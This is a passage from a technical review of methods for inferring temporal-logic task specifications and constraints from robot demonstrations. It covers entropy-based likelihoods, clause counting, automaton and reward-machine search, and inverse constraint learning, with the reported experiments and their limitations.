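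In the trace model, if the same demonstrations satisfy two nested formulas, the stricter one scores at least as well as the looser one. This result does not hold under the one-decision rule. With a slip probability of 0.3 and $\lambda = 10$, five clean runs along the short route count about 130,000 to 1 against the lava clause. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, a good formula has to make the observed actions look like the only good moves without making them look risky. Removing traces from the formula helps make the actions look like the only good moves, while adding traces helps make them look less risky. Under this rule, a learner therefore cannot use subset relations to skip candidates, and wrong dynamics can reverse the order of nested formulas.

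### Fitting the rationality coefficient

If $\lambda$ is zero, the policy is uniformly random. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy approaches the best one available under the assumed dynamics, and its probability of satisfying the formula rises steadily. The learner can therefore use bisection to find the $\lambda$ that matches a target competence. It tries the middle of an interval, computes the success probability, and keeps the half that contains the target.

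For "right after move two" against the leftward wind, the success probability is $0.5/(1+e^{-\lambda/2})$. Suppose the target is 0.45 and the learner searches for $\lambda$ between 0 and 8. The midpoint, 4, gives 0.440, which is too low. Then 6 gives 0.476 and 5 gives 0.462, which are both too high, and the search converges to about 4.4. If the upper end of the starting interval is too low, the learner can double it until it is high enough.

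Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests setting the target success probability to the share of demonstrations that satisfy the specification when there are many demonstrations, and choosing it by hand when there are few. Because the search matches this probability, the size of the reward for success does not affect the resulting policy. If success were worth 2 instead of 1, the search would return half the coefficient and the same policy.

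The dynamics matter in this step too, because the success probability depends on them. A competence of 0.45 requires $\lambda = 4.4$ if the wind overrides half the moves. If it overrides only one move in ten, random actions already succeed 45 per cent of the time and the fitted coefficient is zero, so the learner would treat the same record as aimless behaviour. If five demonstrations all end on the right, the observed share is 1, which no coefficient can reproduce under the stronger wind, so the learner has to choose a lower target or fix $\lambda$ directly.

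### From a decision tree to a compact diagram

Computing the recursion directly requires a tree of every possible history, in which the demonstrator's choices alternate with the environment's responses. With four actions and two responses (slip or no slip), ten steps produce $8^{10}$ traces, or about a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid building this tree by using the same kind of binary decision diagram used to compute random satisfaction rates. For random behaviour, every bit in the diagram is a coin flip, but here the bits that encode an action are the demonstrator's choices.

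Their algorithm scores a formula as follows.

1. It takes a function that returns the next state, given the present state, the action and a fixed number of coin flips.
2. It combines this function with an automaton that checks the formula, over all the steps of the trace. The result is a yes-or-no function of action bits and coin flips, in the order in which they happen.
3. It builds the compressed diagram for that function.
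4. It works backwards through the diagram, averaging at coin flips and applying the soft maximum at action bits, and repeats this for each trial value of $\lambda$.
5. For each demonstration, it finds coin flips that reproduce the observed transitions, follows the corresponding path and multiplies the action probabilities.

When the compression skips an action bit, $\ln 2$ must be added to the value, because the soft maximum of two equal values is $\ln 2$ higher than either. Skipped coin flips need no correction, because the average of two equal values is that same value.

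The dynamics come in at the first step, where Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia take the coin-flip function as given and require it to match every transition probability to within a chosen tolerance. This tolerance measures only how closely the coin flips approximate the supplied model, so the model itself may still be inaccurate.

For an action set $A$, a state set $S$, an automaton with state set $S_\varphi$, and $q$ coin flips per step, they prove that the number of nodes in the diagram is at most

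$$\tau\,(\log_2 |A| + q)\;\cdot\;2^{q}\,|A|\,|S|\,|S_\varphi| .$$

The bound grows linearly with the trace length $\tau$, as noted earlier, and more than doubles with each additional coin flip, so finer transition probabilities can require a lot of computation. The bound is also very loose. For ten steps on the 8-by-8 grid with five coin flips per step, it is about 573,000 nodes per automaton state, while the diagram for the full recharging task had 577 nodes in total.

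### Six demonstrations on the grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on the grid where the robot slips left with probability 1/32. They used the same three-clause recharging task as before, with a limit of ten steps. They gave the learner six unlabelled demonstrations, five of which satisfied the task. In the other, the robot kept slipping left and ran out of time to dry off.

For each of eight formulas, they fitted a policy to the share of demonstrations that satisfied the formula. They then computed the natural logarithm of the likelihood relative to the formula "true", which every trace satisfies and whose policy is uniformly random.

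| Formula | Nodes in the diagram | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | -22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | 850 | -10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | 1,913 | -2 |
| Recharge and do not recharge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| Full task | 577 | 27 |

The full task wins by 12 over the runner-up, which means that the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under it. One failed attempt in six did not prevent this. (The same paper also applies both entropy models to a single failed attempt, and only the causal one favours the true task.)

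A negative score means that random actions predict the demonstrations better than the formula does. "Avoid lava" does far worse than random, even though it is part of the true task, probably because a demonstrator whose only aim was to avoid lava would stay well away from it, whereas one heading for a charger has to accept some risk of slipping into it.

A learner also cannot score the clauses one at a time. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to "recharge and do not recharge while wet" raises the score from 15 to 27. A learner that added clauses one by one, keeping only those that raised the score, would reject "avoid lava" if it tried that clause when the formula contained only "recharge".

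The experiment is a good check that the likelihood can identify a task from imperfect attempts. However, the eight candidates were all combinations of the true clauses, so the learner never had to rule out a plausible but wrong clause. It also used the correct slip probability. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to choose candidates when nobody has written them down in advance.

### Searching for an automaton

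The following year, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published Demonstration Informed Specification Search, which addresses that question. It searches among deterministic finite automata, machines whose next internal state depends only on the current state and the symbol just read. There are infinitely many of these automata, so the demonstrations have to guide the search.

It tries to minimise an energy,

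$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\ln \Pr(X \mid \varphi, M) .$$

The size is the number of bits in a description of the automaton. The surprise $h$ is the negative log likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum-causal-entropy policy, and $\theta$ sets its weight. This is another form of the Bayesian calculation, with a prior that favours small automata, so a lower energy means a higher posterior probability.

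The weight strongly affects how much evidence an extra rule needs. With $\theta = 1$, as in the paper, a rule that takes 20 bits to describe is worth adding only if it makes the demonstrations about 500 million times as likely. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte counts each bit as only 1/50 of a unit of surprise, so the same rule needs to make them only 1.5 times as likely. Both versions recovered the rule about drying off before recharging, although they also differed in other settings.

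The search turns demonstrations into labelled examples, and algorithms already exist for finding small automata from such examples. It starts with a candidate automaton and uses the planner (the program that computes the policy) to predict what a demonstrator pursuing it would do. It then finds points where she could have taken a different path, and calculates how much more or less surprising her behaviour would be if the alternatives at each point were more valuable. If her behaviour would be more surprising, the search picks a path that takes the alternative and satisfies the current candidate, and relabels it as a failure. If her behaviour would be less surprising, the search relabels a failing path as a success. A solver then finds a small automaton consistent with the accumulated labels.

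In the two-route example, suppose the demonstrator takes the long route and the current candidate is "eventually yellow". Under that formula she was equally likely to take either route, so it doesn't explain her detour. The search may generate a short run in which the robot slips into lava but still recharges, and label it a failure. An automaton that forbids lava is consistent with this label, and with a slip probability of 0.3 it raises the probability of the detour from 0.50 to 0.95.

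Some of these guesses will be wrong, so the search uses simulated annealing. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as it proceeds, and it periodically returns to one of the best candidates found so far.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the search as agnostic to the dynamics because it treats the planner as a black box, from which it needs only action probabilities along the demonstrations and samples of how a path might continue. But someone has to give the planner the transition probabilities, and these determine how surprising the demonstrations are and which alternative paths the planner can generate. With an assumed slip probability of zero, the planner would never generate the run that slips into lava. The paper lists faster planners that work without a model as future work.

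Its two experiments used an 8-by-8 grid, a horizon of 15 steps and a coefficient fixed at 10. Wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. In one demonstration the robot goes straight to a charger. In the other it slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a charger.

In the first experiment, the learner was given both complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four colours. In the second, it was given only an unfinished version of the detour, along with the requirements to recharge and avoid lava. In both experiments, the most probable automaton included the drying rule but was not identical to the true one. With the requirements given in advance, the search found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations.

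The savings in time were less striking. The guided search took 542 seconds in the first experiment and 353 in the second, while listing automata in order of size took 617 and 820. Computing a new policy for each automaton took most of the time. It also helped that the learner ignored white tiles and treated a run of the same colour as a single visit, so it did not have to consider tasks that depend on counting steps.

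### Reward machines and a different demonstrator

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines, so the result can distinguish a better success from a worse one. Their likelihood uses another model of the demonstrator. For a candidate machine $R$, it is

$$\Pr(X \mid R, M) \propto \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i, \ell_i, a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i, \ell_i, b)}} ,$$

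where $\ell_i$ is the sequence of labels she has seen before her $i$-th action, $b$ ranges over the available actions, and $\alpha$ is the rationality coefficient. $Q^*$ is the expected long-term reward if she takes the action and then behaves optimally ever after. The model thus describes someone who makes noisy choices but evaluates each one as if she would make no mistakes later.

For a single final choice with a reward of 1 for success, the likelihood reduces to the same one-decision formula as before, but the models differ on earlier choices. In the example with a forgiving place and a narrow path, both moves have the same $Q^*$, so they are equally likely. Under the soft recursion, the move to the forgiving place was four times as likely as the move to the narrow path.

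The transition probabilities along the demonstrations cancel, as usual, but the learner still uses the full transition model to compute the optimal values for every candidate machine. Topper and colleagues give the learner this model, along with the state labels, the possible reward values and the number of states in the machine. They set $\alpha$ to 50 by hand instead of fitting it to a competence.

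Such a high coefficient makes the likelihood so extreme that a prior has almost no influence and the search gets stuck. Topper and colleagues therefore raise the likelihood to the power $1/T$, where the temperature $T$ falls during the search to a fixed minimum. They still apply this minimum when choosing the final machine, so in their recharging grid each observed choice counts as 1/200 of a choice, and 25,000 choices carry the weight of 125. Weakening the likelihood gives more influence to the prior, which favours transitions that give no reward and leave the machine in the same state. The machine with the highest score is therefore not necessarily the most probable one under the stated model of the demonstrator.

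Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grids. The first has the recharging task. In the second, the robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The third is a variant of the coffee task with two machines, one with weak coffee, worth 1, and one with strong coffee, worth 2. For each inferred reward machine, they computed a policy and averaged that policy's true reward over 100 episodes.

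| Task | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward | Inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 1.0 | 1.0 | Missed the drying rule |
| Coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 | Exactly right |
| Two kinds of coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 | One wrong transition |

The learner did better than the demonstrator in both coffee tasks because the demonstrator's choices were noisy, while the learner optimised the reward it had inferred. In the recharging task, the learner scored perfectly despite missing a rule about recharging while wet. The demonstrator rarely did this, so the demonstrations gave little evidence for the rule. The best path did not cross water, so missing the rule did not lower the learner's score. Reward on the training grid is therefore a poor test of whether the inferred specification is right.

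Only the basic coffee grid had random slips, with a probability of 10 per cent per move. The other two were deterministic, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles chance events. All three used the correct transition model.

Topper and colleagues could not compare their method with the earlier search through 930 formulas, because that search requires the subset relation between every pair of candidates, and millions of possible machines form trillions of pairs.

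Another method for learning reward machines relies less on the transition model. Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities after every sequence of labels up to some length. If she behaves differently in the same environment state after two sequences, the machine must be in a different internal state after each, because nothing else in the model could explain the change. For instance, a robot that patrols four rooms in order may head for the second room on one visit to a tile and for the third room on another. A solver finds the smallest machine consistent with all such differences.

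This step compares parts of the observed behaviour with each other, and its constraints contain no transition probabilities. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the solver also infers the state labels. The learner needs the supplied dynamics afterwards, to find rewards that would make the behaviour optimal. However, it must also know the demonstrator's policy in detail, and in practice it has to estimate that policy from many demonstrations. For a grid with 16 states and a reward machine with at most four states, the theorem's guarantee of a correct result requires the demonstrator's action probabilities after histories of up to 256 steps.

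## Methods that leave the dynamics out of the likelihood

A learner with no model of the environment cannot calculate how often random behaviour satisfies a formula or what a planner would do, but it can count the formula's clauses. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses that count to build a proxy for the true likelihood, which would require the dynamics and a model of the demonstrator. The proxy depends only on the formula and on whether each demonstration satisfies it.

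### Counting clauses

Every candidate formula joins clauses of three types with "and":

- "always *a*", for conditions such as staying clear of a threat;
- "eventually *b*", for subtasks that the robot must complete;
- "not *c* until *b*", for subtasks that must happen in a certain order.

The last two types can include a condition, so that the robot has to visit a place only if it can get there. The learner is given the possible conditions and subtasks in advance and can detect which ones hold at each step. It infers which clauses belong to the task.

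The prior includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, whereas a prior on description length would count against including it. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the order of subtasks. The first puts all the subtasks in a single random sequence. The second cuts a random sequence into separate chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each subtask, and imposes no order between chains. The third arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything that branches from it.

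For the likelihood, suppose that a formula has $k_\varphi$ clauses. Each clause is true or false on a given trace, which makes $2^{k_\varphi}$ combinations, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. With no other information, Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely. For a demonstration $\xi$ that satisfies $\varphi$, this gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi)}{\Pr(\xi \mid \psi)} = \begin{cases} 2^{\,k_\varphi - k_\psi} & \text{if } \xi \text{ also satisfies } \psi, \\ 2^{\,k_\varphi}/\varepsilon & \text{if } \xi \text{ violates } \psi. \end{cases}$$

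They chose the constant $\varepsilon$ so that one violating demonstration would cancel the support of four satisfying ones. They also tried a simpler likelihood, which assigns $1-\varepsilon$ to a demonstration that satisfies the formula and $\varepsilon$ to one that does not. Under that version, the ranking of formulas that fit all the demonstrations depends only on the prior.

### The environment that clause counting assumes

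When every demonstration satisfies both $\varphi$ and $\psi$, each demonstration multiplies the maximum-entropy odds of $\varphi$ against $\psi$ by $q_\psi/q_\varphi$, where $q$ is a formula's random satisfaction rate. If $q_\varphi = 2^{-k_\varphi}$ for every formula, this ratio is $2^{\,k_\varphi - k_\psi}$, the same as in clause counting. For satisfied formulas, clause counting therefore matches the maximum-entropy score in one fixed, imaginary environment where random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, independently of the others. The two scores differ for violated formulas, where clause counting uses $\varepsilon$ and the maximum-entropy score uses a term that depends on competence and the random satisfaction rate.

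The two-move robot without wind is in such an environment, and clause counting uses the rates from this windless case for every wind. Under the earlier prior that penalised the conjunction tenfold, a clause-counting learner would therefore always infer the conjunction, rather than a different task for each wind.

The method goes wrong when the environment makes a clause much easier or harder to satisfy by chance. The table compares the evidence for adding one clause to a formula after ten demonstrations that all satisfy the clause.

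| Chance that random behaviour satisfies the clause, given that it satisfies the rest | Maximum-entropy odds with correct dynamics | Clause-counting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

If physics guarantees a clause, for example because a barrier keeps the robot away from the lava, every demonstration will satisfy it, so none is evidence for it. Clause counting nevertheless doubles the odds for the clause with each demonstration, so more demonstrations from the same environment increase the error. For an "always" clause, the prior odds are 4 to 1, and ten demonstrations raise them to 4,096 to 1.

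Assuming that clauses are independent causes a separate problem, unrelated to physics. A required sequence of four subtasks contains six pairs, each counted as a clause. The method therefore puts the probability of getting the sequence by chance at 1 in 64, although a random ordering of four subtasks is correct with probability 1 in 24. Over ten demonstrations, this inflates the odds for the sequence by a factor of about 18,000.

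### Navigation and table setting

In the first test, a simulated agent moved around a plane with places to visit and threats to avoid. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred formula by its overlap with the true one, the number of clauses in both divided by the number in either. When the agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, clause counting recovered the complete task better than the simpler likelihood, which favoured uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied. In another scenario, three of five places had a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors that allow a partial order.

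The researchers placed the five threats at random before each demonstration, so demonstrations could violate a clause that wasn't part of the task. Suppose an agent that ignores a certain threat would run into it in 30 per cent of layouts. Over ten demonstrations it would do so about three times, and if each violation cancels four clean runs, those three outweigh the other seven. If the threat stayed in one place away from the agent's route, the agent would avoid it all ten times, and the learner would conclude that avoiding it was part of the task.

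Redrawing the threats does not help the learner distinguish a required order from a convenient one in the four-place scenario. The places stayed fixed, so an order that was merely convenient on that map would have been equally convenient in every demonstration. The agent was also programmed to avoid the threats, so the study did not test whether the learner would leave a harmless threat out of the specification.

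In the second test, six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true task was to keep the wrists away from a centrepiece, place whichever pieces the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the prior that uses separate chains, the true formula was always among the top five. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra clause, requiring the fork to be put down before the spoon.

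Only four demonstrations broke that order. If one violation also cancels four satisfying demonstrations for a single clause, the four violations cancel 16 of the other 67 demonstrations, and the remaining 51 favour the clause by $2^{51}$ to 1. At that rate, the likelihood supports any habit that people follow more than four times in five. The order of fork and spoon might come from the participants' reach or from where the cutlery started, but the likelihood cannot represent either explanation.

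A later study shows that even a correct clause may come from the set-up. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), participants taught a robot to set a table, and the learner used the same likelihood. Participants could move only one object at a time and could not pick it up again once they had placed it. Given these rules and the robot's available actions, the main task could be completed only by placing the dinner plate, then the small plate, then the bowl. The researchers included this order in the true formula, so inferring it counted as correct whether or not a participant cared about the order.

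The same paper compared learning from demonstrations alone with a method in which the robot performed the task and asked whether the result was acceptable. In simulation, both learners ended up about equally confident, but the formulas learned from demonstrations alone were further from the truth. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations push the learner towards an over-constrained formula. Clause counting would have this effect, because each repetition doubles the odds for every extra clause that the trace happens to satisfy.

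### Adding rejected examples

Shah and colleagues later extended the method to examples labelled unacceptable. Of the $2^{k_\varphi}$ combinations of true and false clauses, all but one violate the formula, so a rejected example that violates $\varphi$ gets a likelihood proportional to

$$\frac{2^{\,k_\varphi}}{2^{\,k_\varphi}-1} = \frac{1}{1-2^{-k_\varphi}} .$$

This is again the maximum-entropy expression with the rate fixed at $2^{-k_\varphi}$, now for a demonstrator who always fails. It equals 2 for a formula with one clause and 1.001 for a formula with ten. Rejected examples therefore do little to distinguish between long formulas that they violate, and mainly count against formulas that they satisfy.

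An expert judged whether each of 24 simulated air-combat exercises achieved three objectives, and this version was trained to predict those judgements. On exercises held out from training, its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for recurrent neural networks.

The objective with the best score was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The formula fitted to all 24 exercises included this limit correctly, but it also required the friendly side to release its weapons and shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy fighters. Neither was necessary, and Shah and colleagues attribute both clauses to how often these events accompanied success. The formula predicts the expert's verdict well in exercises like these, but an agent instructed to satisfy it would have to make attacks that the objective does not require.

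### Fitting formulas without a planner

Other learners look for a formula that is true of the good examples and false of the bad ones, without using the probability of a demonstration. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) looks for the smallest formula that fits, on the grounds that people find small formulas easier to understand. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) also favors minimal size, because one can always build a trivial formula by combining formulas that each separate one good trace from one bad one.

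Readability is a sensible aim, but it does not predict what a demonstrator would do. It also produces the opposite error to clause counting. If no bad example touches lava, "always not red" does not help separate the good examples from the bad, so the smallest formula omits it even if the demonstrator carefully avoided the lava.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) applies this approach to recordings that may contain errors. It groups each recorded trace with every trace within a set Hamming distance, which is the number of true-or-false readings that differ. The formula must agree with at least one trace in each group, although the learner may ignore a limited share of groups. For ten steps with three readings each, a group contains 31 traces if one reading may be wrong and 466 if two may be. The method uses formula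 size and these groups in place of a demonstrator model. The groups allow for faulty sensors, but they treat every reading as equally likely to be wrong, so they do not represent wind, slipping or a person's mistakes.

Fahim and colleagues tested their learner on an air-conditioning system with the rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". They told the learner that the formula must mention air conditioning and occupancy. In three of four runs, it returned "always, if the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". As they acknowledge, this reverses the rule's direction and leaves out the temperature. The formula describes a regularity that separates the examples, but it would be a poor instruction because a controller that never turned the air conditioning on would satisfy it.

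Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, learn from Markov chains instead of traces. Each chain combines a strategy with the environment it runs in and is labelled good or bad. The dynamics are thus part of the input, and the labels take the place of a demonstrator model. The learner computes how likely each chain is to satisfy a candidate formula. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, the learner accepts the formula and sets a threshold halfway between the two. It tries smaller formulas first and can combine several thresholds if no single one works.

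The method was tested on a frozen lake, where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The good strategies came from training an agent to reach a campsite while avoiding holes, and the bad ones from training it only to reach the campsite. The inferred specification was "with probability above 0.76, never enter a hole". It leaves out the campsite because both groups were trained to reach it. When the bad group also included strategies trained only to avoid holes, the specification became "with probability above 0.76, enter no hole until reaching the campsite".

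These formulas describe how two groups of strategies differ on one lake. Roy and colleagues set out to find that difference, but it is not the same as the goal of the good strategies. The threshold also depends on how slippery the ice is, since the same strategies would succeed at different rates on a less slippery lake.

The method of Watanabe and colleagues needs only good demonstrations. It arranges their sequences of labels in a tree and merges sufficiently similar branches to produce an automaton. It then turns the frequency of each transition into a probability, which it interprets as a preference. Instead of using a demonstrator model, the method assumes that people demonstrate preferred behaviour more often. In one test, the learner recovered the structure of the true automaton from 1,000 traces, with every probability within 0.02 of its true value. However, the researchers had sampled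 the traces from that automaton, so the frequencies reflected preferences by construction. A person who usually visits a shipwreck before a school of fish because the wreck is closer can produce the same frequencies as someone who prefers that order.

They also used the five demonstrations from the original grid experiment with lava and water. Their learner took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the maximum-entropy search. It correctly inferred that the robot had to recharge, and to dry off first if it was wet. But it also inferred that the robot had to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because the robot did so in every demonstration that included a drying tile. On a map with no charger that close to a drying tile, a wet robot could never complete the inferred task.

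The researchers note that more varied samples would correct the extra rule if the demonstrator did not intend it. The result also depends on how readily the learner merges branches. When the learner merged more aggressively, the automaton required only that the robot reach a charger, so the researchers supplied the safety rules by hand and blocked merges that would break them. They describe the learned specification as independent of any robot or environment. But they attribute its small size to the fact that demonstrations "inherently reflect physical constraints", so an automaton used on a new map can still contain constraints from the old one.

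### What these methods gain

The main advantage of these methods is that they have no dynamics model to get wrong. In the two-move example, assuming the wrong wind could give odds of 243 to 1 for the wrong simple formula. Clause counting would leave the two formulas tied, which is better for someone who doesn't know the wind. Clause counting can also wrongly favour an irrelevant clause by at most a factor of 2 per demonstration, whereas a maximum-entropy score has no such limit if the estimated rate is too low.

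Clause counting also works where a planner would be impractical. To score a table-setting demonstration, the learner needs only a record of which conditions held at each step, not the participants' actions or a model of how people move their arms. The difficulty depends on the number of conditions rather than the number of possible arm positions. The search can still be slow. On the navigation tasks, it took Shah and colleagues about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for fifty.

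Whether it is enough to find a regularity in the traces depends on how it will be used. An engineer who wants to flag unusual behaviour in the system that produced the traces may want the formula to include the habits and physical limits, because a departure from them could indicate a fault. A robot that will pursue the task somewhere else has to distinguish the regularities the demonstrator was trying to bring about from the rest.

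## What demonstrations cannot settle even when the dynamics are known

A learner with the right dynamics, the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations can still be unable to identify the task, because some pairs of formulas predict the same behaviour in the demonstrator's environment but require different behaviour elsewhere.

### Formulas with the same likelihood

A trace is possible if it begins in the demonstrator's starting state and every transition in it has a nonzero probability under the assumed dynamics. If the same possible traces satisfy two formulas, $\varphi$ and $\psi$, then both entropy models give the formulas the same likelihood, whatever the demonstrations.

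In the maximum-entropy model, an impossible trace has weight zero, so the satisfying traces have the same total weight for both formulas, $W_\varphi = W_\psi$, and random behaviour satisfies both at the same rate, $q_\varphi = q_\psi$. The demonstrations are possible traces, so the same ones satisfy both formulas and the estimated competence is the same. The likelihood depends on the formula only through these quantities, so it is the same for both.

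In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the proof is by backward induction from the end of the trace. A complete trace has value $\lambda$ if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so every possible complete trace has the same value under both formulas. Suppose the values agree for every possible history of $t+1$ steps. The value of an action after $t$ steps is an average over next states with nonzero probability, so it agrees too, and so does the soft maximum over actions. The values therefore agree at every step back to the first. The two policies are then identical for every $\lambda$ and succeed equally often, so fitting $\lambda$ to a given competence gives the same $\lambda$ for both formulas.

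Bayes' rule then reduces to

$$\frac{\Pr(\varphi \mid X, M)}{\Pr(\psi \mid X, M)} = \frac{\Pr(\varphi)}{\Pr(\psi)} \quad \text{for every set of demonstrations } X .$$

On a map without lava, "eventually yellow" and "eventually yellow, and always not red" agree on every possible trace, so only the prior can separate them. If the lava clause takes ten bits to describe and the prior falls by a factor of $e$ per bit, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 against the clause. The prior used with clause counting gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Under either entropy model, a thousand demonstrations on this map would leave both odds unchanged, even though a robot would take different paths under the two formulas once the map had lava.

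The proof depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Raising the slip probability from 1/32 to 0.3 therefore cannot distinguish two such formulas, but adding a new tile or lengthening the trace may. For example, suppose the robot needs at least nine steps to reach the only charger (yellow), and the nearest water (blue) is eight steps beyond it. A robot with 15 steps cannot reach the charger and then the water, so "eventually yellow" and "eventually yellow, and never blue afterwards" agree on every possible 15-step trace, but they differ on some 20-step traces.

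Formulas that almost agree are also hard to tell apart. If random behaviour satisfies one formula 25 per cent of the time and a slightly looser one 25.1 per cent of the time, each demonstration that satisfies both favours the stricter formula by only 1.004 to 1 under the maximum-entropy score. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes about 580 such demonstrations.

This problem affected Demonstration Informed Specification Search, the guided search through automata. Its best automata accepted different continuations from the true task after the robot had visited a tile of a certain colour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the layout and the 15-step limit, which made one such tile effectively a dead end, so the traces that would have exposed the difference did not arise. Many of the alternatives had exactly the same energy, so the preference for small automata did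 not separate them either. The researchers call it "a fundamental limitation of demonstrations" that, without a strong prior or other information, a learner cannot distinguish tasks whose policies are closely correlated in the workspace.

### Avoiding failure and avoiding the point of no return

Safety rules are especially prone to this ambiguity. The failure set, $F$, contains the states that the task itself forbids, such as touching a wall. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which no control policy can guarantee staying out of the failure set:

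$$\text{BRT}(F) = \{\, s : \forall \pi_a \;\exists \pi_d \;\exists t \ge 0 \;\text{ with }\; \xi_s^{\pi_a,\pi_d}(t) \in F \,\} .$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the controller's policy, $\pi_d$ is the behaviour of disturbances such as wind, and $\xi_s^{\pi_a,\pi_d}(t)$ is the state at time $t$ after starting from $s$. The tube always contains the failure set, and the dynamics determine how much larger the tube is.

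Inverse constraint learning tries to infer what a demonstrator was avoiding from her reward and a set of safe demonstrations. It looks for highly rewarding behaviour that she could have chosen but did not. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions this method recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure set itself, as researchers had commonly assumed.

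They first show that an expert who must never enter the failure set has the same best policies as one who must never enter the tube. The first expert must also stay out of the tube, because a policy that enters it cannot guarantee avoiding failure. The second stays out of the failure set because that set lies inside the tube.

The rest of the proof follows one round of learning:

1. The learner starts with no constraint. It computes a policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy, and the entropy term gives every state some probability of a visit.
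2. It trains a classifier to tell the states its own policy visits from the states the expert visits. The best such classifier scores a state by $\ln(\rho_{\text{learner}}/\rho_{\text{expert}})$, where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits the state.
3. The expert never visits the tube, so the score is infinite there. Her own entropy term makes her visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally, so the score is finite everywhere else.

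The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube. In effect, the learner forbids everything the expert never does, which is the largest constraint consistent with her behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make the opposite choice and select the smallest forbidden set that explains why the expert gave up reward. It also shows three forbidden regions that are all consistent with the same paths. Because the demonstrations fit both the largest and the smallest set, choosing either one acts as a prior.

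The proof assumes a perfect solver and an expert who covers the whole safe region. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks that share a constraint make such coverage more realistic. If coverage is poor, the learned set can be larger than the tube, because the learner also forbids safe states that the expert had no reason to visit.

The equivalence also depends on how the expert treats chance. The definition of the tube assumes the worst possible disturbance. On the grid where the robot slips left with probability 1/32, the worst case is a slip at every step, so the tube can extend several tiles to the right of the lava. A demonstrator who accepts a small risk will cross those tiles, usually without harm. Some possible traces then satisfy "avoid lava" but not "avoid the tube", so a learner can distinguish the two specifications from demonstrations. The exact equivalence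 applies to deterministic systems and to experts who guard against the worst case.

To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated a simple car, described by its position and heading, that had to drive between various start and goal points around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could control its speed and turning rate in the range ±1.5, and a less agile one in the range ±0.7. Disturbances could push either car by up to 0.6 in each direction. They trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations, each for a different start and goal. They then ran inverse constraint learning on each car's data and separately computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states.

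The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was also larger. Both learned constraints resembled the computed tubes, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. The result supports the theory well, but it comes from one simple system with two settings. They label their accuracy scores as a comparison with the true failure set, so the evidence that the learned constraints match the tubes is mostly visual. The experiment also suggests why earlier researchers missed the effect. A sufficiently agile system can turn away or stop almost at once, so its tube is nearly the same as the failure set.

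A learned tube is useful if the system stays the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses one to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a filter on those labels to correct unsafe commands. In four simulated environments, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. The tube is better than the failure set for this purpose, because a filter that intervenes only when the car touches the obstacle is too late to prevent the collision. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which makes good actions easier to find in one environment but is harder to reuse in another than the reward it was computed from.

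### Two cars and a wall

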